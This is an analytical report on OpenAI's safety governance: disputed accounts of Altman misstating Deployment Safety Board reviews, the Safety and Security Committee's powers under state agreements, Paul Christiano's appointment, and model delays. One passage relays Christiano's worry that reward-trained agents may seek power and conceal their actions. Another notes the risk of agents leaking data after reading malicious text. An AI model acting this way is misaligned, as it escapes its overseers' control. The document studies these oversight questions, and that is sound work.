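In late 2022, according to press accounts, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. About a year later, he told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need the DSB's review. Murati testified that this was untrue. The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. It probably did go through the DSB, because Murati made sure of it.

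### Three features and one approval

The first story comes from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. The Journal published an excerpt in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. She found out by asking for the documentation, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), a rougher summary that misspells some of the names.

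Neither summary specifies which feature had the approval, what the other two did, or whether those two had already reached anyone outside the company. "Winter 2022" presumably means the end of that year, since OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft only that summer. GPT-4 did not come out until March 2023, so none of its features can have been on general release when Altman spoke. A limited test would still count as a release, and Microsoft had just run one in India, but neither summary connects that test with the three features. The story is therefore evidence that Altman gave the directors wrong information about approvals, but not that OpenAI released either of the other two features without approval.

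Altman could have made an honest mistake. The DSB may have been handling three requests at once, and he may have confused "submitted" with "approved" or repeated what someone on his staff had told him. That would be easier to excuse if the features were routine, but they were controversial enough for the directors to hear about, so he had good reason to check before speaking.

The directors were badly placed to spot an error themselves. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and Tasha McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were. The board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to bring in. Even an expert would have struggled, because there was no standard test. In her deposition for the *Musk v. OpenAI* trial, Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Robertson and colleagues. Directors in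 this position rely heavily on being told that a competent committee has reviewed and approved a model. McCauley said in her own deposition that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Toner's request was a good check because it needed no technical knowledge. She only had to ask for the record of each approval. But this method works only if a director thinks to ask, and one who trusts the chief executive usually won't.

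### What Murati was told about the lawyers

Murati described the second dispute under oath, in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest report of it. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth.

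Her reason was a conversation with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and later became its chief strategy officer. After speaking to Altman, she checked with Kwon and found "misalignment" between the two men. She testified that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. Peters writes only "the board", but probably means the DSB, since the passage is about the DSB and OpenAI's directors did not normally review individual models.

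Peters does not name the model either. The name comes from the deposition of Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist who voted to dismiss Altman. Before the vote, Sutskever had sent three of the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him about that section in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, she calls it "the Turbo matter" and asks about GPT-4 Turbo by name. That section concerns the same three people and the same alleged lie, so Murati very probably meant GPT-4 Turbo too.

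The evidence against Altman in Sutskever's memo and Hagey's article seems to come largely from Murati, so together with her testimony they are closer to one source than three. Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in that section of his memo came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it", he said. Hagey's article described the same screenshots, and thezvi presumed in *OpenAI #12*, a long commentary on the article, that Murati was one of its sources too.

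According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Kwon, OpenAI's head lawyer, denied having said that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the DSB. His denial contradicts Altman's account and is the closest thing to independent support for Murati's.

There is still some doubt about whether Altman lied. He cited the legal department, and Murati checked with one person. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember. If somebody else was running the legal department by then, they might have given Altman a different answer. Or Kwon might have said that a review was probably not required, and Altman might have left out the "probably". Murati's word "misalignment" could describe that kind of misunderstanding, although her flat "No" could not. She had also seen Altman do this sort of thing before. She testified that her concern was about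 him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

### Did GPT-4 Turbo get its review?

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a major model, without sign-off from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), or only came close to doing so before Murati got it reviewed.

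Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that there was no review, but on 7 May he asked Schizer, the governance expert, only to assume this. Piedmont Exedra notes that Schizer's job was to give an opinion on the facts if Molo proved them, not to establish them. KTVU reported that the judge instructed the jury more generally that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts. The timing was also awkward for Molo, because the jury had watched Murati's deposition only the day before. He may have had evidence that the review was late or incomplete, but Piedmont Exedra's report does not mention any.

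thezvi also wrote of "the decision not to go through the safety board", as though the model had skipped it. But he was working from Hagey's article, more than a year before the jury heard Murati. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, did have Murati's testimony to work from. That article repeats what she said about Altman and the lawyers but leaves out what she did next, so a reader could easily come away believing that nobody reviewed the model.

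Murati's own statement is better evidence than any of these. She was chief technology officer and was describing her own actions under oath. She does have a reason to prefer this version, since she would look bad if she had suspected that a model needed a review and released it anyway. But the statement also helps OpenAI, which competes with the company she now runs, Thinking Machines Lab. She also seems to have had no wish to bring Altman down. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify dismissing him.

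Sutskever, who wrote the memo, said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He explained that he had learned no new facts that changed his view, but had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. Nobody has shown what Altman wanted. He may have been trying to get the model past the DSB, or he may have been carelessly passing on what he thought was the legal position.

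Peters's account of Murati's testimony includes neither the date nor the result of the review. If the review finished after the launch, OpenAI would have been in breach for a time, as Microsoft was in India. The phrase "to be safe" suggests she acted before the launch, but a dated approval from the DSB would be much better proof. Until one appears, GPT-4 Turbo should not be listed as a model released without sign-off.

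### Avoiding a reviewer without overruling it

A senior person could have kept GPT-4 Turbo away from the DSB without overruling it, by telling the launch team that the new model fell below the DSB's unpublished threshold. The DSB's members would then have had nothing to approve or reject, whether they had a veto or could only give advice.

There can be a reasonable case for exempting a model from review. GPT-4 Turbo was a version of a model that the DSB had already reviewed, and a committee that has to start again with every faster or cheaper version will soon have little time for anything else. thezvi, who thought Altman's conduct justified firing him, objected to lying about the lawyer's opinion but called the idea of exempting GPT-4 Turbo "not crazy". But a chief executive with a product to launch should not be the one who decides when a model is exempt.

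Invoking the lawyers also made the claim harder to challenge. Murati could have argued with Altman about whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, since she probably knew at least as much about that as he did. An engineer would find it much harder to dispute a legal opinion, and asking the chief executive to prove that he has one can sound like an accusation. Murati was senior enough to go to Kwon herself, but a product manager two levels below her who heard the same thing from Altman would quite likely have gone ahead with the launch.

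False exemptions are harder to catch than false approvals because someone told that no review is needed has no document to ask for, unless the rules require one. Toner was able to ask for a document that should have existed. A sensible rule would require whoever grants an exemption to write down the reasons and send them to the reviewer before launch, with enough time to object. This would add a page of writing for each exempt release.

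A stronger version lets the reviewer decide what it reviews, as OpenAI's SAG now does in doubtful cases. A committee that controls its own remit may keep enlarging it, and managers may then look for ways to avoid asking it. SAG also answers to management, so its power to decide what it reviews does not protect against a chief executive who is determined to avoid a review. An outside body with the same power would provide that protection, but only if someone told it that the model existed.

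### What Altman and OpenAI answered

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

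Molo also raised the testimony of Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, who he said had accused Altman of lying about OpenAI's safety processes, among other things. KTVU reported that Altman disagreed with Molo's description of what Sutskever had told the board. Altman conceded that he and the board had clearly stopped trusting each other and disagreed sharply. When asked about McCauley's accusation of a "toxic culture of lying", he said he was not aware of it "in those words".

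In these answers, Altman doesn't address the three GPT-4 features or identify which lawyer, if any, had told him that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the DSB. Molo is partly to blame, because the questions in these reports are mostly about Altman's character, and a witness who is asked whether he is honest will naturally say yes. Asking him to name the lawyer would have been more useful.

OpenAI had given a general answer two years earlier, when it published a summary of a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal after his return. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) quoted the summary as stating that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust but did not explain what had caused that loss. Both disputes could still have been real, since the directors could have thought GPT-4 Turbo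 harmless and still objected to a chief executive who gave false accounts of its review. The former directors' testimony about Altman's candour supports this reading, as does Murati's description of her own criticism of him as "completely management related".

At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on how little he knew first-hand, which was a fair criticism of his memo. At the trial, the defence called Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, who testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. KTVU reported him as saying, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." Kolter joined the board in August 2024, about nine months after GPT-4 Turbo was announced, so his experience does not cover either dispute.

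Microsoft's lawyer asked Altman what rights Microsoft would have to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work) if OpenAI chose not to sell it. Altman answered that Microsoft could commercialize only to the extent that OpenAI did so itself or with other partners, and that if OpenAI held some research back for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either." If he described the contract correctly, OpenAI can keep its most advanced technology out of Microsoft's products without relying on the DSB. It is unclear from his answer whether this also applies to ordinary models.

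### The verdict

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting. He argued, in essence, that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and award damages that Khaleej Times put at $150 billion. He did not sue over the DSB, and the safety reviews came into the case as evidence of whether Altman was honest and whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Even that use was disputed at Sutskever's deposition, where the lawyers argued about whether a magistrate judge had allowed questions on the whole process that led to Altman's dismissal or only on the dismissal itself.

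On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The time limits were two to three years, depending on the claim. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plan for a for-profit subsidiary, and that he sued only after OpenAI became a serious competitor to his company, xAI. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Under her instructions, clearing OpenAI also cleared Microsoft.

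Musk lost because he sued too late, so the jury did not need to decide whether Altman had misled the directors about GPT-4's features or misled Murati about the lawyers. KTVU's account of the verdict includes no finding on safety approvals. Neither OpenAI nor Musk's supporters can therefore fairly cite the verdict as proof that Altman told the truth about the DSB or that a court accepted Murati's testimony. An appeal would probably not change this, because the appeals court would first have to decide whether Musk sued in time.

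## How the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are defined

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a small committee of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Under agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It is much less clear whether a major release needs the committee's approval beforehand or can go ahead unless the committee objects. OpenAI has not published the two documents most likely to clarify this. The committee began with far less power, and OpenAI's safety policies still describe weaker powers than the agreements do.

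### From recommendations to delays

OpenAI had no Safety and Security Committee when it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Besides the "medium" limit on releases, that version barred further development of any model whose risk after safeguards scored above "high". Management decided on releases, and the board could reverse those decisions, but only if it heard about them in time. During the GPT-4 episodes, directors had often heard late or by accident.

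The board created the SSC on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board, so its role was advisory. It was hardly independent of management. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, and five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. The employees knew the models far better than any outside director could, so their advice was probably useful. But all five ultimately worked for Altman and were unlikely to stop a launch he wanted.

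The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, which led to a change in the committee itself. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) lists Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the five employees are not on the list. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

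"Along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board could each delay a release, or that they could do so only together, in which case the committee alone could still only make recommendations. OpenAI also didn't specify who decides when a concern has been "addressed", so the power may fall short of a veto. A formal resolution on the committee's powers, which the board passed the day before the announcement, might clear up both points, but OpenAI has not published it.

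### The April 2025 framework

Seven months later, OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which gives the committee a smaller role. The internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does most of the work before a launch. It recommends safeguards and approves the company's threat models, which describe how a particular harm could come about. It may consult outside experts. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, even if members disagree. OpenAI keeps a record of SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. Under the framework, SAG should also keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which suggests that OpenAI expects most launches to go ahead.

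The Safety and Security Committee may review management's launch decisions and require reports from management, but the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the board, not the committee. OpenAI had announced the previous September that the committee had the authority to delay a release, but the framework does not mention this authority.

SAG also recommends changes to the framework, and management decides whether to adopt them. In September 2024, OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. The committee may well have approved the 2025 version, but the framework's text doesn't require the committee's approval.

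### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The committee's strongest powers come from OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm, now called OpenAI Group PBC, into a public benefit corporation (a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit). State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California both had a claim to supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds its assets in California.

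OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware announced that it would not object to the restructuring, in return for similar commitments.

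Under both states' terms, the SSC may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Delaware's summary adds that this applies "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so management can't reject a halt on the grounds that a model passed its tests. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in only three areas and deliberately excludes persuasion. The SSC could still halt the release of a model that was dangerously good at manipulating people, even if it crossed no threshold.

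On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of its stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In principle, a director who supports a costly delay is therefore doing what the company's charter requires. The restriction applies to the directors, not to the executives who prepare a launch.

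Kolter, as the committee's chair, sits on the nonprofit's board but cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. He has the right to attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and that board's committees, but he cannot vote. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. He therefore learns what the directors learn, which depends on what management tells them. Such rights would not have revealed the India test, which, according to the New Yorker, Altman left out of his briefings. Only the chair has these rights, so other members of the SSC have to rely on Kolter or on their own seats on OpenAI Group's board.

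### What the states can enforce, and for how long

Disputes over the California agreement go to the state's Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines and lists no remedies, so a judge would have to decide what to order. California would have a strong case if OpenAI released a model after the committee had halted it, or moved the committee into the for-profit company. Its case would be much weaker if the committee never used its powers, because OpenAI promised only that the committee would have them.

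The agreement doesn't let California stop a release itself or entitle the state to a copy of the SSC's decisions. Senior staff of OpenAI Group must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but no clause provides for meetings with the SSC. The state may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain corporate changes, such as a change of control, not to examine a model.

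Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", which gives the attorney general a broad basis for going to court. The attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's corporate governance.

The California agreement has no end date, and OpenAI cannot leave it without the state's written consent, but some of its terms could lapse. The nonprofit can appoint OpenAI Group's directors only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can choose to give up. The promises about the SSC don't depend on those shares. But if the nonprofit no longer chose the directors, the committee would be relying on a contract with a company the nonprofit no longer controlled.

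Another weak point is that OpenAI only has to give California "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority. There is no minimum notice period, and the state doesn't have to agree. OpenAI could argue that it may shrink the committee's powers as long as it gives notice. California could reply that the same paragraph promises that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. California probably has the better argument about halting releases, but its argument about the committee's lesser powers is weaker.

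### OpenAI's policies after the agreements

Neither of OpenAI's safety frameworks reflects these promises. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, mentions the SSC once, where it says that OpenAI presents material updates to the framework to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the document, and the Irish board also oversees the most serious risks for European purposes. The framework refers readers to an appendix of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments, and there the chief executive decides. On the day it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

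Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in early September 2026. It found that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although OpenAI had said it would review it at least once a year. The framework doesn't mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, or that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra had reached it by September. In August, OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the framework, mainly to cover monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not list the SSC's powers among the changes.

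The omission looks more like neglect than defiance, and OpenAI's promises to the states bind it whatever its policies contain. But an employee who wants to know who can stop a launch will probably look in the Preparedness Framework and conclude that only the chief executive and the full board can. According to Not For Private Gain, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. But that framework omits the SSC's power to halt a release, which appears only in the state agreements, and California's agreement sets no fines.

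### Does a release need the committee's approval?

The California agreement can be read as requiring the SSC's consent to a release or as giving it only a power to object. It requires the nonprofit and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If a launch is one of those actions, OpenAI needs the committee's consent. But the agreement's wording on releases specifically gives the committee authority to require safety measures or a halt, which is only a power to object.

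The approval right may not cover individual launches. It applies to safety and security actions "as described above", and the preceding text is about OpenAI's "processes and practices" for developing and deploying models. On that narrow reading, the committee would approve how OpenAI tests its models, and management would decide on each launch. The word "effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the right has real force, or that the committee approves things in practice without formally signing anything.

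The agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so past practice is some guide to what the right means. Kolter testified in May 2026, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had held up others by asking for more data "prior to final review". A final review sounds like a regular step that models must pass, which would fit a rule requiring the committee's consent. "Requested" sounds as though somebody else made the decision, although people with a veto often phrase things politely. In its public statements, OpenAI doesn't treat the committee's approval as a step. When it wrote in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, it cited the Preparedness Framework and did not mention the SSC.

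Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the nonprofit has approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a release. The power to halt a release is certain, and it gives the SSC a veto over management. Approval rights are plausible for major models, and Delaware's description of the committee as "a critical decision maker" supports this reading. But nothing public proves that each release needs a recorded approval, so a release without one would not clearly break the rules. The contract would probably show whether approval is required. OpenAI had to send California a copy promptly, along with any important amendments, so the state should know the answer.

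### Triggers, overrides and disclosure

No published document defines what brings a release before the committee. In 2024, OpenAI promised briefings on "major model releases" without defining "major". The approval right depends on the phrase "safety and security", which Not For Private Gain points out OpenAI has never publicly interpreted. Management seems to make the initial decision about which launches to bring to the committee, much as the product teams may have done for the joint board with Microsoft. The committee has one advantage over that board, since it can halt any release it hears about, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

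OpenAI also has not published the committee's voting rule. Under majority rule, three of the five members would have to vote to stop a release. If a release needs the committee's approval, a tie or the lack of a quorum could also stop it.

Management can't override the committee under the state agreements, and it seems the directors of OpenAI Group can't either. The nonprofit's full board probably can, since a board can normally overrule a committee it created. Altman has one vote on that board. Overruling the committee once might not count as a "material change" to its authority, so OpenAI might not have to tell California. The nonprofit's directors would still have to justify the decision by the nonprofit's mission, which would be uncomfortable if a court examined it.

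An outsider would struggle to learn of a breach. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026, but the agreement doesn't require the report to list the committee's approvals, objections or delays. OpenAI must tell California if it changes the committee's powers, but if it ignored those powers, the state would have to find out from a meeting, a journalist or an employee.

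### Members, staff and information

In early September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group, according to Not For Private Gain. Those nine included D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, three of the four people named to the SSC in 2024. When they vote on whether to delay a model, they are deciding about a product of a company they also help to run.

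Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, thought that the overlap badly weakened the nonprofit's right to hire and fire OpenAI Group's directors. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Hedley still counted the committee's power to halt releases as a "silver lining". It is easier to imagine three directors voting to delay a launch for a month than all nine dismissing themselves, so the overlap probably weakens the committee less than it weakens the nonprofit's general control. The overlap also has a practical benefit, because directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans directly.

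Some directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI's products released quickly. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to the company or its market. One of them is D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs Poe, a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer. A customer isn't necessarily careless about safety, since it may be the first to suffer from a faulty model. OpenAI's safeguard against divided loyalties is a yearly training course for directors who serve on both boards, taught in part by the for-profit company's compliance chief.

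The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff worked for them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grant-making, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no safety researchers because it was a "grantmaking organization" and the for-profit company "ensures safety". This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that the committee reads evidence prepared by the people whose work it is supposed to check.

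Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must lend the nonprofit, free of charge, any employees, models and research it reasonably needs. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company's unwillingness to share resources therefore can't easily explain the lack of staff. If the board backed it, the SSC could probably get a few engineers to rerun a safety test. Those engineers would still work for the company they were checking, so outside experts would be better for the most sensitive questions.

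The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on OpenAI's safety teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the committee may be getting less evidence than it did in 2025, although OpenAI could have moved the same people elsewhere and kept running the same tests.

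### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, which runs the business.

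Christiano's appointment made him the second director to serve only the nonprofit, about seven weeks before a deadline in the state agreements. Delaware required two such directors, including Kolter, within a year of the restructuring. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter. That probably includes Christiano, although he wasn't a director when OpenAI signed. "Current" more likely means serving at the deadline, and it would be odd for California to reject a new outsider in favour of an existing director who had given up a seat on the for-profit board.

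Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI systems may soon be able to do all the research needed to improve AI. OpenAI has predicted this could happen within 18 months, while Christiano guesses it will take between several months and several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these figures express a personal belief and don't come from a precise model.

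Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion", and he wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. His views make him more likely than most directors to vote for a delay, and he can read a technical report without help. His technical knowledge addresses a problem Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had as directors, when they felt unable to judge how risky GPT-4 was.

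Christiano's main worry is automated research, which would happen inside OpenAI, possibly long before anyone released the model doing it. The committee's clearest power, though, is to halt releases, the only kind of halt the state agreements mention. The committee also oversees development as well as deployment and can require safety measures, which might include slowing down a training run. Christiano may have to rely on these vaguer powers to deal with automated research.

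The Foundation's announcement also describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models. It says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal is broad enough to cover tests of OpenAI's competitors, and it removes the most obvious conflict, in which he would help the government evaluate his own company's models.

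Christiano's colleagues at CAISI may still have to test models from a company whose safety committee he sits on. The announcement doesn't mention any recusal on the OpenAI side, so he could presumably take part if the SSC had to decide how to respond to a bad result from CAISI. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) connected the appointment to a wider complaint that AI companies hire government officials to influence regulation. It described him as a former head of the agency, while the Foundation describes him as a current adviser, a role that makes the conflict more immediate but gives him less influence over the agency. The government also loses one of its more experienced evaluators for the work he knows best. The SSC probably gains more from his expertise than it loses in independence, provided he keeps to the recusal.

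### Outside check or ordinary board oversight?

It is reasonable to call the SSC an outside check. Its members answer to a nonprofit whose legal duty is to a public mission, and OpenAI's management cannot dismiss them. Its chair has no seat on the for-profit board. Most importantly, the committee's power over releases is harder to abolish than a voluntary policy is to rewrite, because OpenAI promised two states to preserve that power and California can take it to court. Few other company committees have such backing from a state government. Todor Markov, another former employee, said the outcome of the restructuring was better than he had expected.

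Almost every large company has board committees that question management and can say no. Like the SSC, an audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, is made up of part-time directors who rely on management for most of their information. But at a listed American company, the audit committee hires an outside auditor to check the figures. The state agreements don't require the SSC to use anyone similar. Most of the SSC's 2024 members also help govern the business. In a Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) article on the restructuring, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. Kolter's later testimony about delays weakens that objection but doesn't fully answer it, because a delay that management readily accepts doesn't show what would happen in a serious disagreement.

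The committee is best described as ordinary board oversight with an unusually strong power, the right to stop a release. The states protect that right, but they don't provide the evidence the committee would need to use it or ensure that it is willing to. Christiano suggested judging AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard outsiders can't yet say much about the committee, because its contract, founding resolution and votes are all private. Publishing the contract would be the easiest improvement, but changing the membership would do more. If the 2024 members all still serve, two of the five have no seat on OpenAI Group's board, and replacing one of the other three with a director who serves only the nonprofit would give such directors a majority.

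## OpenAI's releases and delays since 2024 and the committee's part in them

OpenAI has held back several models for safety reasons since 2024, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally asked for two delays. It is not publicly known whether the committee asked for any of the announced delays. The clearest public link between the committee and a named model is its review of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI has attributed the 2026 delays to its own policy and its safety staff.

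| Event | Who announced it | Who reportedly decided | Known sign of the SSC acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview released, September 2024 | OpenAI | Not stated | Reviewed the safety assessment |
| Open-weight model delayed, July 2025 | Altman | OpenAI | None |
| Astra slowed, August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework | None on the release |
| GPT-6 Astra released, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | The SSC, according to one press report | None in OpenAI's safety announcements |
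| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, citing its researchers' concerns | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra released, November 2026 | OpenAI | Not stated | None |

### o1 and the open-weight model

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It had rated the model a "medium" risk, the highest rating at which its policy then allowed a release. Four days later, OpenAI gave the SSC new members and the authority to delay launches, and wrote in the same announcement that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for o1.

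The committee probably reviewed o1 before o1-preview launched, because OpenAI's launch post mentioned board-level review by the committee. The board passed its resolution on the committee's new powers only after the launch, so at the time of the review the committee could most likely only advise, and Altman was probably still a member. The review shows that the committee saw the evidence on a major model, but not that the launch depended on the committee's opinion.

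The next public delay came in July 2025, when Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. He said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because weights can't be taken back once they are out. He had already postponed the launch once, in June. OpenAI released the model in two sizes, as gpt-oss, on 5 August. Before the release, its staff had trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve, and had concluded that it stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI said SAG, its internal advisory group, had reviewed that work.

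This is the sort of delay a safety committee might ask for, since the release was irreversible and more testing could answer the question. It could well be one of the two delays that the SSC requested, but Altman presented it as OpenAI's decision and did not mention the committee.

### What Kolter has said and declined to say

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, gave an interview to the Associated Press days after OpenAI signed its agreements with California and Delaware. O'Brien (2025) described the committee as having the authority to halt releases, but Kolter put it more mildly, saying it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

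He also told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He said its remit covered agents that might leak data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights, the use of models to help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

Six months later, Kolter was less guarded at the Musk trial. He testified to the two formal requests and to other delays caused by requests for data. Field and Lopatto, who covered the trial live, also reported the two formal requests. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

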